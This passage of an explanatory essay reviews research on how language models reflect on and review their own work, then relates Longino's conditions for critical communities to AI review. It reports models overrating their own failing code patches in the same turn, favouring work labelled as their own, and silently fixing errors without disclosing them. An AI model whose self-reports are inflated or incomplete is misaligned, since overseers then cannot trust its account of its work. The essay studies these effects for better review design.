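The 2 percent figure understates how much reflection helped, because many first answers were already right. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it gave a possible answer. This cut token use by 29.9 percent, but average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. By that measure, further reasoning had corrected about one in five of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, though some of the loss in accuracy may have come from the program that decided when to stop.

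The study did not count corrections that a model made before its first complete answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined reflection throughout the reasoning of four models. They distinguished rechecking, where a model verifies a result it already has, from rethinking, where it changes its approach. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40 to 58 percent of reflective steps, and about 85 to 95 percent of those rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

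Long and colleagues then built a program that recognises the start of a recheck and looks up similar past ones. If those rarely turned up an error, the program prompts the model to move on. This saved up to 20.3 percent of the tokens without lowering accuracy. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, used a simpler method. They blocked the word "wait" when the model gave it a low probability, which shortened answers by 8.4 to 18.7 percent with nearly the same accuracy. Removing rechecks had almost no effect on accuracy, while stopping at the first answer, which also prevents rethinking, lowered it by several points, so most of the benefit of reflection may come from rethinking.

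### Results for newer models

The models in *First Try Matters* date from 2025. A more recent paper, *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. Solving these puzzles often requires reinterpreting a clue, so a model has plenty of reason to revise its answer. *AhaPro* compared the first and final answers in each model's visible reasoning.

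All 11 models improved, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. For five of them, the last column of the table uses the accuracy rule to give the first-answer accuracy above which revision would lower the score if both rates stayed the same.

| Model | First answer | Repair rate | Damage rate | Final answer | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% | none |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 58.4% | 79% |
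| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 19.4% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 42.8% | 49% |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 26% |

Some of these gains depend on a low starting score. MiniMax M3 was almost three times as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one, and it improved only because so few of its initial answers were right. Qwen 3.8 Max could start from a much higher score and still improve.

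The models still often failed to keep their improvements or fix the conflicts they noticed. Guo and colleagues tracked whether each change of mind brought a model closer to the right answer and the evidence for it. Depending on the model, 7.7 to 60.2 percent of these improvements were lost later in the reasoning. When a model explicitly noticed a conflict in its reasoning, it failed to revise it effectively in 32.7 to 66.9 percent of cases.

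Visible reasoning may be only part of what a model does. GPT-5.6 Sol's recorded reasoning averaged 105 characters per puzzle, about one sentence, so the figures for it probably leave out most of its corrections. The before-and-after comparison also excludes attempts with no clear first and final answer.

### Why training on reflections improves the first answer

Models become more accurate after training on long solutions full of reflections, even though their own reflections correct few mistakes. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct solutions in which the right answer came up more than six times. They cut the solutions at six different points, after the first through the sixth appearance of a possible answer, and had the original model write the endings. This gave six training sets with the same number of tokens, which they used to train two small models.

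The models trained on solutions with six possible answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on solutions with one, even though the six-answer set covered only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that solutions with repeated reflection show a model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it choose a good one at the start. They did not test this explanation directly.

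Training on more examples of successful correction did not make models better at correcting their answers. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training solutions that corrected a wrong answer from zero to 100 percent. Accuracy showed no trend, and the chance that a wrong answer would be followed immediately by a right one stayed at about 4 to 6 percent. Reinforcement learning also did little to improve correction. In two models, it improved first answers by 7.7 and 4.6 points but increased the gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

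Learning to judge answers can also make a model better at producing them. The small models of Yu and colleagues often solved more problems after learning to check steps, even with the checking turned off. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for checking its own answers became about as good at solving problems as one rewarded for solving them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that when the model stopped improving at solving problems, its developers had it judge its own attempts for a while, which sped up training.

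In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced 20 percent of a model's programming exercises with the task of judging whether a given program was correct. Qwen3-4B scored 59.0 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, after training on this mixture, and 56.6 percent after training on programming exercises alone. They also used this test to choose the best version of the model, so the score may be a little high. When the model was trained only on judging, its average score over several programming tests was slightly lower than before the training.

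### Reviewing a finished answer

Stav and colleagues asked five newer models to review their own finished answers. The repair and damage rates below come from the study's counts for two of those models. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions. The Gemini column uses 2.5 Pro for HLE and 3 Pro Preview for the rest.

| Task | Haiku 4.5: accuracy | Repair / damage | Gemini Pro: accuracy | Repair / damage |
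|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 75.6 → 93.6% | 74% / 0% | 97.0 → 100% | 100% / 0% |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8 → 31.9% | 14% / 24% | 80.9 → 82.3% | 9% / 0.5% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0 → 34.5% | 20% / 38% | 84.0 → 85.1% | 25% / 3% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 11.0 → 13.5% | 12% / 77% | 34.2 → 35.4% | 16% / 27% |

On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose by 2.5 points because it had few right answers to begin with, though the gain was too small to rule out chance. Gemini Pro was far better at keeping its right answers on BBEH, but it also had few wrong ones to fix. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already have corrected itself while reasoning, which leaves less for a later review to fix.

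The effect of revision depended heavily on the type of task. Across the BBEH tasks, revision tended to help more where an answer was easy to check. It was less reliable in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a single clue to several words. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved.

Ruan and colleagues tried using extra computation to choose among a model's finished answers. Their Qwen3-4B model, whose training included judging programs, wrote ten solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem and judged each one 64 times. Choosing the solution with the most favourable judgements did not improve the model's score. Letting the same model reason for longer before answering raised the score from 59.0 to 62.0 percent.

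DeepSeekMath-V2, by contrast, could judge its finished work well. Ruan and colleagues attribute their model's failure to the fact that a finished program does not show the reasoning behind it. A proof does, which may make it easier to review. The training also differed, since DeepSeekMath-V2 practised on its own proofs while Ruan and colleagues' model practised on another model's programs. Kumar and colleagues had already found that practice on another model's work may not carry over to a model's own. In one of their experiments, training on fixed examples raised a model's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3 to 59.8 percent, but when the trained model revised its own programs, its score fell from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

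## Finding out why a model misses its own errors

A model can miss an error because it lacks the knowledge needed to detect it, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Missing knowledge has to come from outside, for example from a document, a tool or a better-informed critic. A different prompt or a new conversation may be enough to get the model to use knowledge it already has, and this takes far less effort.

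Both causes are common. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) examines cases where models failed to recall a fact. In 37.8 percent of them, the model could still recognise the fact when a second question presented it, and in the other 62.2 percent it could not. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes models that had to report which attribute a prompt had assigned to which item. When a model named the wrong attribute, a simple program could often read the right one from the model's internal activity.

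### The same error in the model's turn and the user's turn

To separate the two causes, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1. When Tsui began the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and had the model continue from there, the model ended its turn without comment. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model replied in a new turn that the answer was 2 and explained why.

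A model that corrects the error in the user's message must know enough to correct it in its own. Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. If the model never corrects the user's error, the blind spot counts as zero. On school arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 65.2 percent of cases when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9 percent when it was in its own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97 percent.

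Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode turned off, using three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 GSM8K problems with an error that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution, and the third has 448 harder mathematics problems with real errors from another language model. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent, so the models corrected about a third as many errors in their own turn as in the user's. The table gives their average accuracy, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

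| Errors | Model's turn | User's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K with inserted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. One word cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the models must already have had the knowledge they needed to correct their errors.

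Neither version of the test includes an instruction to check for errors, so the 64.5 percent figure describes how models behave when nobody has asked for a review. When the error is in the model's own turn, the model can simply stop, but an error in a user's message comes with an expectation of a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of whose turn the error is in from the effect of where it comes in the conversation.

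In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and gave the model the same instruction to audit the work in every condition. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. Without a copy, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected the claim in none of 30 arithmetic problems. With a copy in the memory block, it did so in 26. At least one kind of copy significantly increased rejections in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task.

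The copy also shows the model which claim to examine, and earlier experiments had found that models are weak at locating errors. Chen and colleagues tested this effect by marking the claim with brackets or tags that did not assign it to anyone. They attribute part of the increase to the marking and part to the new role. Final answers did not become more accurate, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error.

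### The explanation from training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to teach models to answer questions. People who write or rate these examples prefer polished answers, so few examples include a mistake and its correction. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In five widely used training sets, at least half of the answers contained none of these words and 95 percent contained at most one. In two large sets of answers from reasoning models, the median answer contained 30 in one set and 170 in the other.

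To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0 percent. Over 98 percent of the examples were not mathematical, but the model got better at correcting mathematics, which suggests that it had learned a habit more than new facts. Some of the reduction came from lower accuracy when the error was in the user's turn. On GSM8K, that accuracy fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent, while accuracy when the error was in the model's own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent.

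Reasoning models had small blind spots, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own turn. This fits the explanation, since their training contains many corrections.

Tsui also found a pattern in the internal activity of two small models that marks whose turn text belongs to. Subtracting this pattern while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own turn raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 1.9 percent to as much as 31.4 percent. Adding "Wait" barely changed the pattern, so that prompt must work in some other way, and a model may respond to one remedy but not the other.

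### Errors that models make themselves

Most of these tests used errors that the model under test had not made. Tsui also collected mathematical and factual errors that three small models had made, and showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The blind-spot formula isn't useful here because the models had, by definition, left all of these errors uncorrected in their own turn.

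Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2 percent of the inserted GSM8K errors but only about 6 of 138 mathematical errors of its own. The second set of problems may have been harder, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On another test, the three models corrected a larger share of their own errors when the olympiad-level problems were left out, but still only 10.5 to 12.5 percent.

Much of the difference comes from how the errors arose. An inserted error is often one that the model would not have made, so the model can correct it. A model's own error usually comes from a gap in its knowledge or a failure in its reasoning, which moving the text to another turn doesn't fix. The 64.5 percent measures how strongly placing an error in the model's own turn suppresses corrections that the model is able to make. It doesn't predict how many real errors the model will correct after a change of turn,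 which for these small models was between one in 23 and one in nine.

Tsui treats that share as a minimum estimate of the model's unused knowledge, since another prompt might bring out more. But some of the corrections may just be second attempts that happened to succeed, like those Tyen and colleagues got by restarting from a random step.

### Rating a patch in the turn that produced it

A stronger model may have more unused knowledge about its own errors. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) gave models reported problems from real software projects, along with the relevant files. For each problem, the model wrote a patch (a code change meant to fix it), and the project's tests showed whether the patch worked. The model also rated how likely the patch was to be correct, in the same response, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared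 in the user's message.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random ratings and 1 for perfect separation.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it rated a random passing patch above a random failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to about 92% when it rated them in the turn after writing them, and 89% when it did so in the same response. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches, while the ratings of passing patches changed less.

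The effect appeared only in on-policy tests, where a model judges work it has just produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two conversational formats, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the problem and set an approval cut-off that lets too many bad patches through.

In a new conversation, GPT-5 could tell almost all of these mistakes from its successes, even though it had made them itself. Tsui's much lower figures come from far smaller models and a harder task. GPT-5 only had to detect errors, by rating a failing patch lower than a passing one, while the models in Tsui's test also had to repair them to reach the right answer. The benefit of a new conversation may also depend on the kind of work, since Song found only a modest benefit with planted errors.

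In a related test, Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the security risk of its code with different reasoning budgets. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Whether authorship labels matter

In the same test, Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a new conversation. They told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these three versions. Ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn.

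Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that labels alone shift scores. Ten models each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The elements were ready-made sentences, so no model could recognise its own writing style. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The researchers paired each judge's own selections with others it had rated about equally without labels, then asked it to rate them again with the label "your own selection" or "another language model".

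Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those with the other label about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges favoured the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of the others. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the others more.

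Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small effect. The average difference of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale equals about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, slightly more than the half point in the other study. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which Khullar and colleagues would have counted as little change.

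The two studies also used different material. An insecure patch has a flaw that a judge can find in the code, while the appeal of a set of story elements is largely a matter of taste. A label may influence a judge more when there is little other evidence, but neither study tested this. A shift in scores also doesn't necessarily make a judge worse at telling good work from bad, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves AUROC unchanged. The story selections had no right answers, so that study couldn't check whether the shift made its judges less accurate.

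For code or mathematics, moving the work out of the model's own turn therefore seems to matter more than what the prompt says about who wrote it. Leaving the author out of the prompt has no drawback and avoids both effects.

### Corrections that models do not mention

Reasoning models sometimes reach the right answer despite an earlier error, without pointing the error out. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. With 3 + 4 = 6 inserted, the model's reasoning ended at $20. In its final answer, the model added 3 and 4 correctly and gave the correct total of $18.

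Three models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 silently corrected the error on 55 to 78 percent of GSM8K problems and openly corrected it on fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7 percent of cases and silently in 20.1 percent.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally, and they tested two other explanations. They rewrote the problems with new numbers and names to see whether the models had memorised the answers, and silent recovery remained common. They also removed the question from the prompt to see whether the models were ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again. Recovery became less frequent but did not disappear. The second test is not decisive because the faulty reasoning still contains the sum 3 + 4, which a model could redo while writing its answer.

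Phan and colleagues also calculated the average difference in the models' internal activity between final answers that recovered from an error and final answers that had nothing to recover from. Adding this difference while Qwen3-4B worked on problems with inserted errors raised its accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent. Adding it also made models better at finding errors in other people's solutions, so it seems to affect error detection more generally.

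As in Tsui's tests, the effect was much weaker for errors the models made themselves. On unmodified GSM8K problems where the reasoning reached a wrong result, the final answer was right in only about 5 to 11 percent of cases, depending on the model. Amplifying the pattern brought only modest gains on ordinary tests. Phan and colleagues suggest that errors on hard problems come from missing knowledge, which more checking cannot supply.

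### People judging their own arguments

People also seem to check an argument more carefully when they think it is someone else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked people to choose an answer to each of five short logic problems and argue for it. The participants then saw each problem again with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another person. For one problem, the argument was actually their own, and a different answer was shown as theirs.

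About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Of the rest, 56 percent rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58 percent in a second. In the first experiment, they rejected more of their arguments for wrong answers (66 percent) than for right ones (41 percent), and the share of right answers rose from 41 to 62 percent. At one stage of the second experiment, people gave a quick answer and then had to justify it. At that point, those who later missed the switch changed 24 percent of their right answers and 20 percent of their wrong ones, so justifying an answer had not helped them judge it.

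The switch changed the apparent author, but it also meant that everyone who had first answered wrongly now read that they had given the right answer. They could improve just by sticking to it. Trouche and colleagues think people examine an argument closely when they disagree with its conclusion. A model that reviews its work in a new conversation has no rival answer to defend, so it may not become as critical.

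*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the study, raises another doubt. The analysis left out people who noticed the switch, and those people tended to be better at the problems. The rest may simply have paid less attention to both the problems and their own answers.

### Cheap remedies to try before adding a second model

Since models miss some errors because they don't use knowledge they have, it makes sense to first try simple ways of getting them to use it. The trial should use answers the model itself produced on the task, because planted errors make every remedy look better than it is. It should also include right answers, because Tsui's tests contained only wrong ones and so don't show how often "Wait" leads a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

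1. Put the work in a user's message in a new conversation, and don't say who wrote it. For comparison, have the model solve the same problems again from scratch.
2. Turn on the reasoning mode if the model has one. Without it, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5 percent of Tsui's cases with an error in its own turn, and with it in 89.4 percent.
3. Add "Wait" after the answer and let the model continue. This only works if the user can write into the model's turn, which many commercial services do not allow.
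4. Quote a doubtful claim on its own and ask whether it is true. This requires some idea of where the error might be.

The evidence on "Wait" and similar prompts is mixed. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), one model changed its results no more often when "Wait" was inserted after correct steps than when the neutral word "Next" was, although the models judging its text rated it as more like a revision. This suggests that the word alone does little damage, but stronger wording is riskier. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), prompts telling the model that its reasoning might be wrong raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a mathematics test by 6.0 points and lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4.2.

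Hints about what to look for can have a similar drawback. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) concerns questions with an unstated condition that the model knows about but tends to overlook. Prompts that led models to mention such conditions made them more accurate when a condition applied, but also made them assume one when there was none. By the accuracy rule, such a hint is worth using only if the model gets enough answers wrong without it.

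None of these remedies adds information about the problem. If a model has learned a false fact, misunderstands a term or doesn't know a method, it will probably approve the resulting mistake whether the mistake appears in a user's message, is followed by "Wait" or is shown in a new conversation. It will often repeat the mistake in fresh attempts and answer incorrectly when asked directly about the underlying fact. Such errors call for a test result, a reliable document or a critic with different knowledge. A second model will not help if it has learned the same mistake.

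## Longino's four conditions for criticism that changes beliefs

Scientists who share a mistaken assumption can check one another's work and still miss the error, as can two models that have learned the same mistake. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino set out four conditions a scientific community needs to meet for criticism to expose and change such assumptions. She has revised them since. They concern how a community organises criticism more than how any one member reasons.

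### The gap between data and theory

Longino starts from the premise that data alone do not settle which theory is right. Data often consist of correlations, while a theory may claim that one thing causes another, so a scientist cannot deduce the theory from the data. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004), Longino gives the example of a hormone whose level is correlated with a behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour if hormones regulate the processes in which they occur, but not if the hormone is only an effect or by-product of those processes.

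The belief that hormones regulate such processes is a background assumption. It connects the data to a hypothesis, and scientists who rely on it usually take it for granted. Personal preferences and social values can therefore enter a theory through its background assumptions, even when scientists collect the data carefully.

Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, places this view between two older ones. The logical positivists thought that evidence supports a hypothesis through logical form, as premises support the conclusion of a valid argument, but supporters of rival theories often cite the same data. Thomas Kuhn and other holists replied that a theory shapes the observations meant to test it, which makes it hard to see how supporters of rival theories could debate productively. Longino thinks people can state the data, the hypothesis and the background assumption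 separately, so two scientists who draw different conclusions from the same data can argue about the assumption that divides them.

Someone first has to notice the assumption, which is hard for the people who hold it, so Longino looks to critics with other points of view. She treats objectivity as a property of a community's methods. In her view, a community is more objective the better it keeps individual preferences from deciding which assumptions it accepts.

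In *The Fate of Knowledge*, Longino (2001) traces the idea that knowledge depends on criticism partly to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1859 that even a true opinion is unlikely to be the whole truth and that people forget the reasons for it when nobody disputes it. Longino agrees with Mill that critical discussion is necessary, but she thinks some kinds of discussion merely spread one person's preferences to everyone else. Her four conditions are meant to rule those out.

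### The four conditions and their purposes

Longino uses the term "transformative criticism" for criticism that can change what a community believes and does. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), she lists four features a community needs to make such criticism possible.

1. Venues. There must be "publicly recognized forums" where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. Public discussion brings assumptions into view that their holders have never stated.
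2. Uptake. The community must do more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs and theories must change over time in response to criticism, or else its members could go on publishing objections without correcting anything.
3. Shared standards. There must be publicly recognised standards for evaluating theories, hypotheses and observational practices. Critics appeal to these standards to show that an objection matters to the community's goals. The standards oblige members to attend to relevant criticism, and they also limit how much criticism the community has to answer.
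4. Equality of intellectual authority. Agreement must result from critical dialogue in which all relevant perspectives are represented, and not from political or economic power or the exclusion of dissenters. A useful objection may come from any point of view, so a community that arbitrarily excludes one damages its own knowledge.

A community can meet the uptake condition without accepting every objection. When a critic shows that an assumption lacks firm support, the community has to abandon it only if it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's goals, values or other assumptions. Otherwise, Longino explains, members need only admit that the assumption could be wrong and hold it with less confidence.

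The standards are open to criticism too. They include the goals of the research, rules of method, ethical guidelines and some background assumptions. A critic can challenge any of them by appealing to other standards that the community holds fixed for now.

Longino has renamed the fourth condition. Alvin Goldman, a philosopher who also studied the social side of knowledge, objected to the idea that everyone deserves equal authority on scientific matters. He thought Longino had tacitly conceded the point by adding the words "among qualified practitioners". Wray replies that Goldman misread the condition, which is meant to keep power and exclusion from producing agreement. In the 1996 version, Longino states outright that people with different training or past records need not have equal authority on every matter.

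Longino now calls the condition tempered equality of intellectual authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), any perspective is initially presumed capable of contributing, but the people who hold it can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism or respond to it. Authority can therefore vary for reasons relevant to the inquiry, such as competence and responsiveness, but not for arbitrary ones.

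### An example from the economics of the household

One of Longino's examples is how economists have modelled families. In standard models, they treat the head of the household as the main economic actor and assume that a spouse, children and elderly parents share the head's interests. Longino argues that this hides the other members' independent interests and indirectly supports welfare and family policies that treat such a household as the norm.

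The assumption connects data to theory as described above. Suppose an economist knows only how much each household spends in total. If all the members want the same things, total spending shows what the household wants, but if their interests differ, the same figures may show only what the person in control wants.

Each of the four conditions affects whether economists would find and correct this assumption. A journal that published only objections to statistical methods would provide no venue for criticising the assumption. For uptake, economists would have to build models in which members have separate interests, or show that doing so makes no difference to the question under study, rather than merely concede the point in a footnote.

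The dispute also shows why standards need to be open to criticism. An economist who defends the usual model could say it is simpler because it contains fewer kinds of economic actor. If a rival model fits the data equally well, Longino argues, simplicity can rule it out only if simpler theories are more likely to be true. The economist would have to defend that assumption about the world.

Equality of authority matters because people whose interests such models leave out may be quicker to question them. Longino argues that a community that excludes people on arbitrary grounds loses whatever objections they would have raised. She does not claim that women are naturally inclined to prefer certain kinds of theory, and she finds no evidence that they are.

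### Whether the conditions lead to truth

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, argued in the 1990s that Longino's account collapses into relativism. He read it as identifying truth with a kind of acceptance, which would leave no principled basis for saying that a community is wrong about something.

Wray replies that Longino does not define truth as agreement. On her account, knowledge differs from opinion because it has survived criticism from a variety of perspectives and helps people succeed in practical projects. She also counts diagrams and physical models as knowledge, and these can be accurate or inaccurate in some respect but are not true or false the way a sentence is. Kitcher had moved closer to this reading by the time he reviewed her 2001 book. In that review, *The Third Way* (2002), he takes Longino to hold that science aims at representations that match reality in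 the respects that matter for a given purpose.

Wray's reply deals with what Longino means by knowledge, but a person designing a review has the more practical worry of whether a group that meets the conditions is more likely to be right. The philosopher Louise Antony pointed out that social interaction can strengthen or even create biases. Wray answers that Longino endorses only interaction that meets the four conditions, but that answer helps only if the conditions reliably keep such biases out.

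Longino admits that an assumption every member shares will escape criticism, however well the community is organised. It may even grow stronger, because surviving in a community with good critical practices makes it look well tested. She therefore distinguishes two kinds of justification. A claim is justified in the narrow sense if it has survived scrutiny from every perspective inside the community, and in the broad sense if it has also survived scrutiny from the perspectives outside it. Her remedy is criticism from other communities, though the ones that could help may be too far away in space or time.

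The conditions make some errors easier to find but do not guarantee the truth, and Longino does not claim that they do. Whether criticism is working should be judged by an independent check on the results, if one exists. Without such a check, people who agree after good criticism may still share the same mistake.

### Which differences between critics matter

Longino wants critics with different points of view, but philosophers disagree about which differences are useful. *Is Helen Longino's Contextual Empiricism a Feminist Philosophy of Science?* (Conti Lorenzo, 2020) responds to objections from Kristen Intemann and Janet Kourany. Both defend standpoint theory, which holds that people in oppressed or marginal groups can gain a better view of some matters by reflecting critically on their position.

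Intemann argues that Longino seeks diversity of values and interests when she should seek diversity of social position. On this view, the most useful critics are people who know a field from the inside but belong to a group it has historically excluded. They understand the field well enough to criticise it and are less likely to share its assumptions.

Conti Lorenzo answers that Longino's term "points of view" covers social position as well as values. Longino does not rank one kind of difference above the others in advance. She also wants communities to do more than let dissenters speak. In a passage Conti Lorenzo quotes from *The Fate of Knowledge*, Longino writes that potentially dissenting voices "must be cultivated" so that they are developed enough to be a source of criticism.

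Intemann and Kourany also object that if no values have special standing, a community might have to include members of the Flat Earth Society in astronomy or tobacco companies in cancer research. Kourany proposes making a critic's authority depend partly on their social position and political involvement.

Conti Lorenzo would let such views in and rely on the four conditions to defeat them. People who refuse to change their minds in response to criticism fail the uptake condition and lose their place in the discussion. A tobacco company's influence comes from its money and political power, which do not count as sources of authority under the fourth condition. An appeal to its profits would also probably fail the community's shared standards. This approach avoids a difficulty for Kourany's solution as well. Someone who gives certain values special authority in science needs a further argument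 for why it was wrong for men to favour theirs.

The defence is more convincing for critics who openly refuse to listen than for those who know how to seem responsive. A company can answer every objection politely and then raise a new doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that opponents of limits on fossil fuels have exploited the complexity of climate research to spread public doubt about it. Even if a community eventually rejects such criticism, answering it takes time and money.

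A critic needs enough knowledge of the work to understand it and enough distance from its authors to question what they take for granted. Conti Lorenzo and the standpoint theorists could both accept this despite their disagreement about social position, and it is a better guide to choosing critics than difference for its own sake.

### Where the conditions need more detail

Tempered equality is the least developed of the four conditions. Kitcher agrees with Longino that giving the uninformed an equal vote would be a disaster, but he thinks she only sketches how to avoid this. He also thinks she conflates two problems that call for different kinds of inclusion.

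Sometimes nobody in the discussion thinks of the right hypothesis because the people likely to think of it are absent. Kitcher's example is the study of dominance in primates, which concentrated on aggression between males until women entered the field in large numbers in the 1970s. The women showed that apparently subordinate males could reproduce successfully by making friends with females. The remedy is to bring people with other perspectives into the research itself.

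The other problem is research that produces correct results but serves only some people's interests. Medical research, for instance, has favoured the diseases of rich countries over infections that kill vast numbers of people elsewhere. Adding researchers with different backgrounds would not necessarily change that. Kitcher wants the institutions that fund research to consider the people whose interests are being ignored.

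A proposed amendment to Longino's theory gives diversity of perspective a central role and specifies three of the four conditions more fully. It is partly a response to industries that manufacture doubt, and partly to Goldman's suggestion that science needs a "healthy dogmatism". But Longino's version of uptake already allows some dogmatism, since people may keep an assumption that a critic has questioned but not shown to conflict with anything else they accept. This may be useful, because a scientist who gave up a theory at the first serious objection might lose a good one.

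More communication between critics is not always better either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Kevin Zollman used mathematical models of scientific communities to compare patterns of communication. When each member shared results only with two neighbours, the community was more likely to settle on the correct hypothesis than when everyone heard from everyone else, though it took longer. The fully connected community could settle on a false hypothesis before anyone had tested the alternatives properly. Sarita Rosenstock, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner later found that the advantage disappears in larger communities or when one hypothesis is clearly better than the other. Members of these modelled communities share results but not reasons, so the models do not test Longino's conditions directly. They do suggest that a venue can be public without showing every critic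 the others' opinions from the start.

### What carries over to language models

Longino wrote about communities of people, so her conditions apply to language models only by analogy. The analogy is closest when an answer depends on an assumption that the model's own review does not check. In the gift-bag problem, GPT-3.5's answer depended on the unstated assumption that the figure of 0.75 did not already account for the absent guests, and its review did not check this.

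Models can also share blind spots, and the judges that overrated the same two Olympiad proofs seem to have done so. This resembles the case that worries Longino most, where an error survives because everyone who could object to it makes the same assumption. But we can't tell from the scores whether the judges shared an assumption, because a shared lack of mathematical skill could have had the same effect.

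Longino thinks that everyday knowledge also depends on background assumptions, which people absorb from infancy and use in the most ordinary inferences. In a footnote to *The Fate of Knowledge*, she mentions Cyc, an artificial intelligence project that tried to write such common-sense assumptions into a database. A language model picks up its assumptions from training text without anyone writing them down, so its users have even more reason to look for ways to expose them.

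Other errors have little to do with points of view. A program can catch an arithmetic mistake, for example, more easily than a panel of critics can. Longino's conditions are more useful where no reliable check exists and the answer depends on interpretation, as when a model reviews a research plan or decides what a vague request means.

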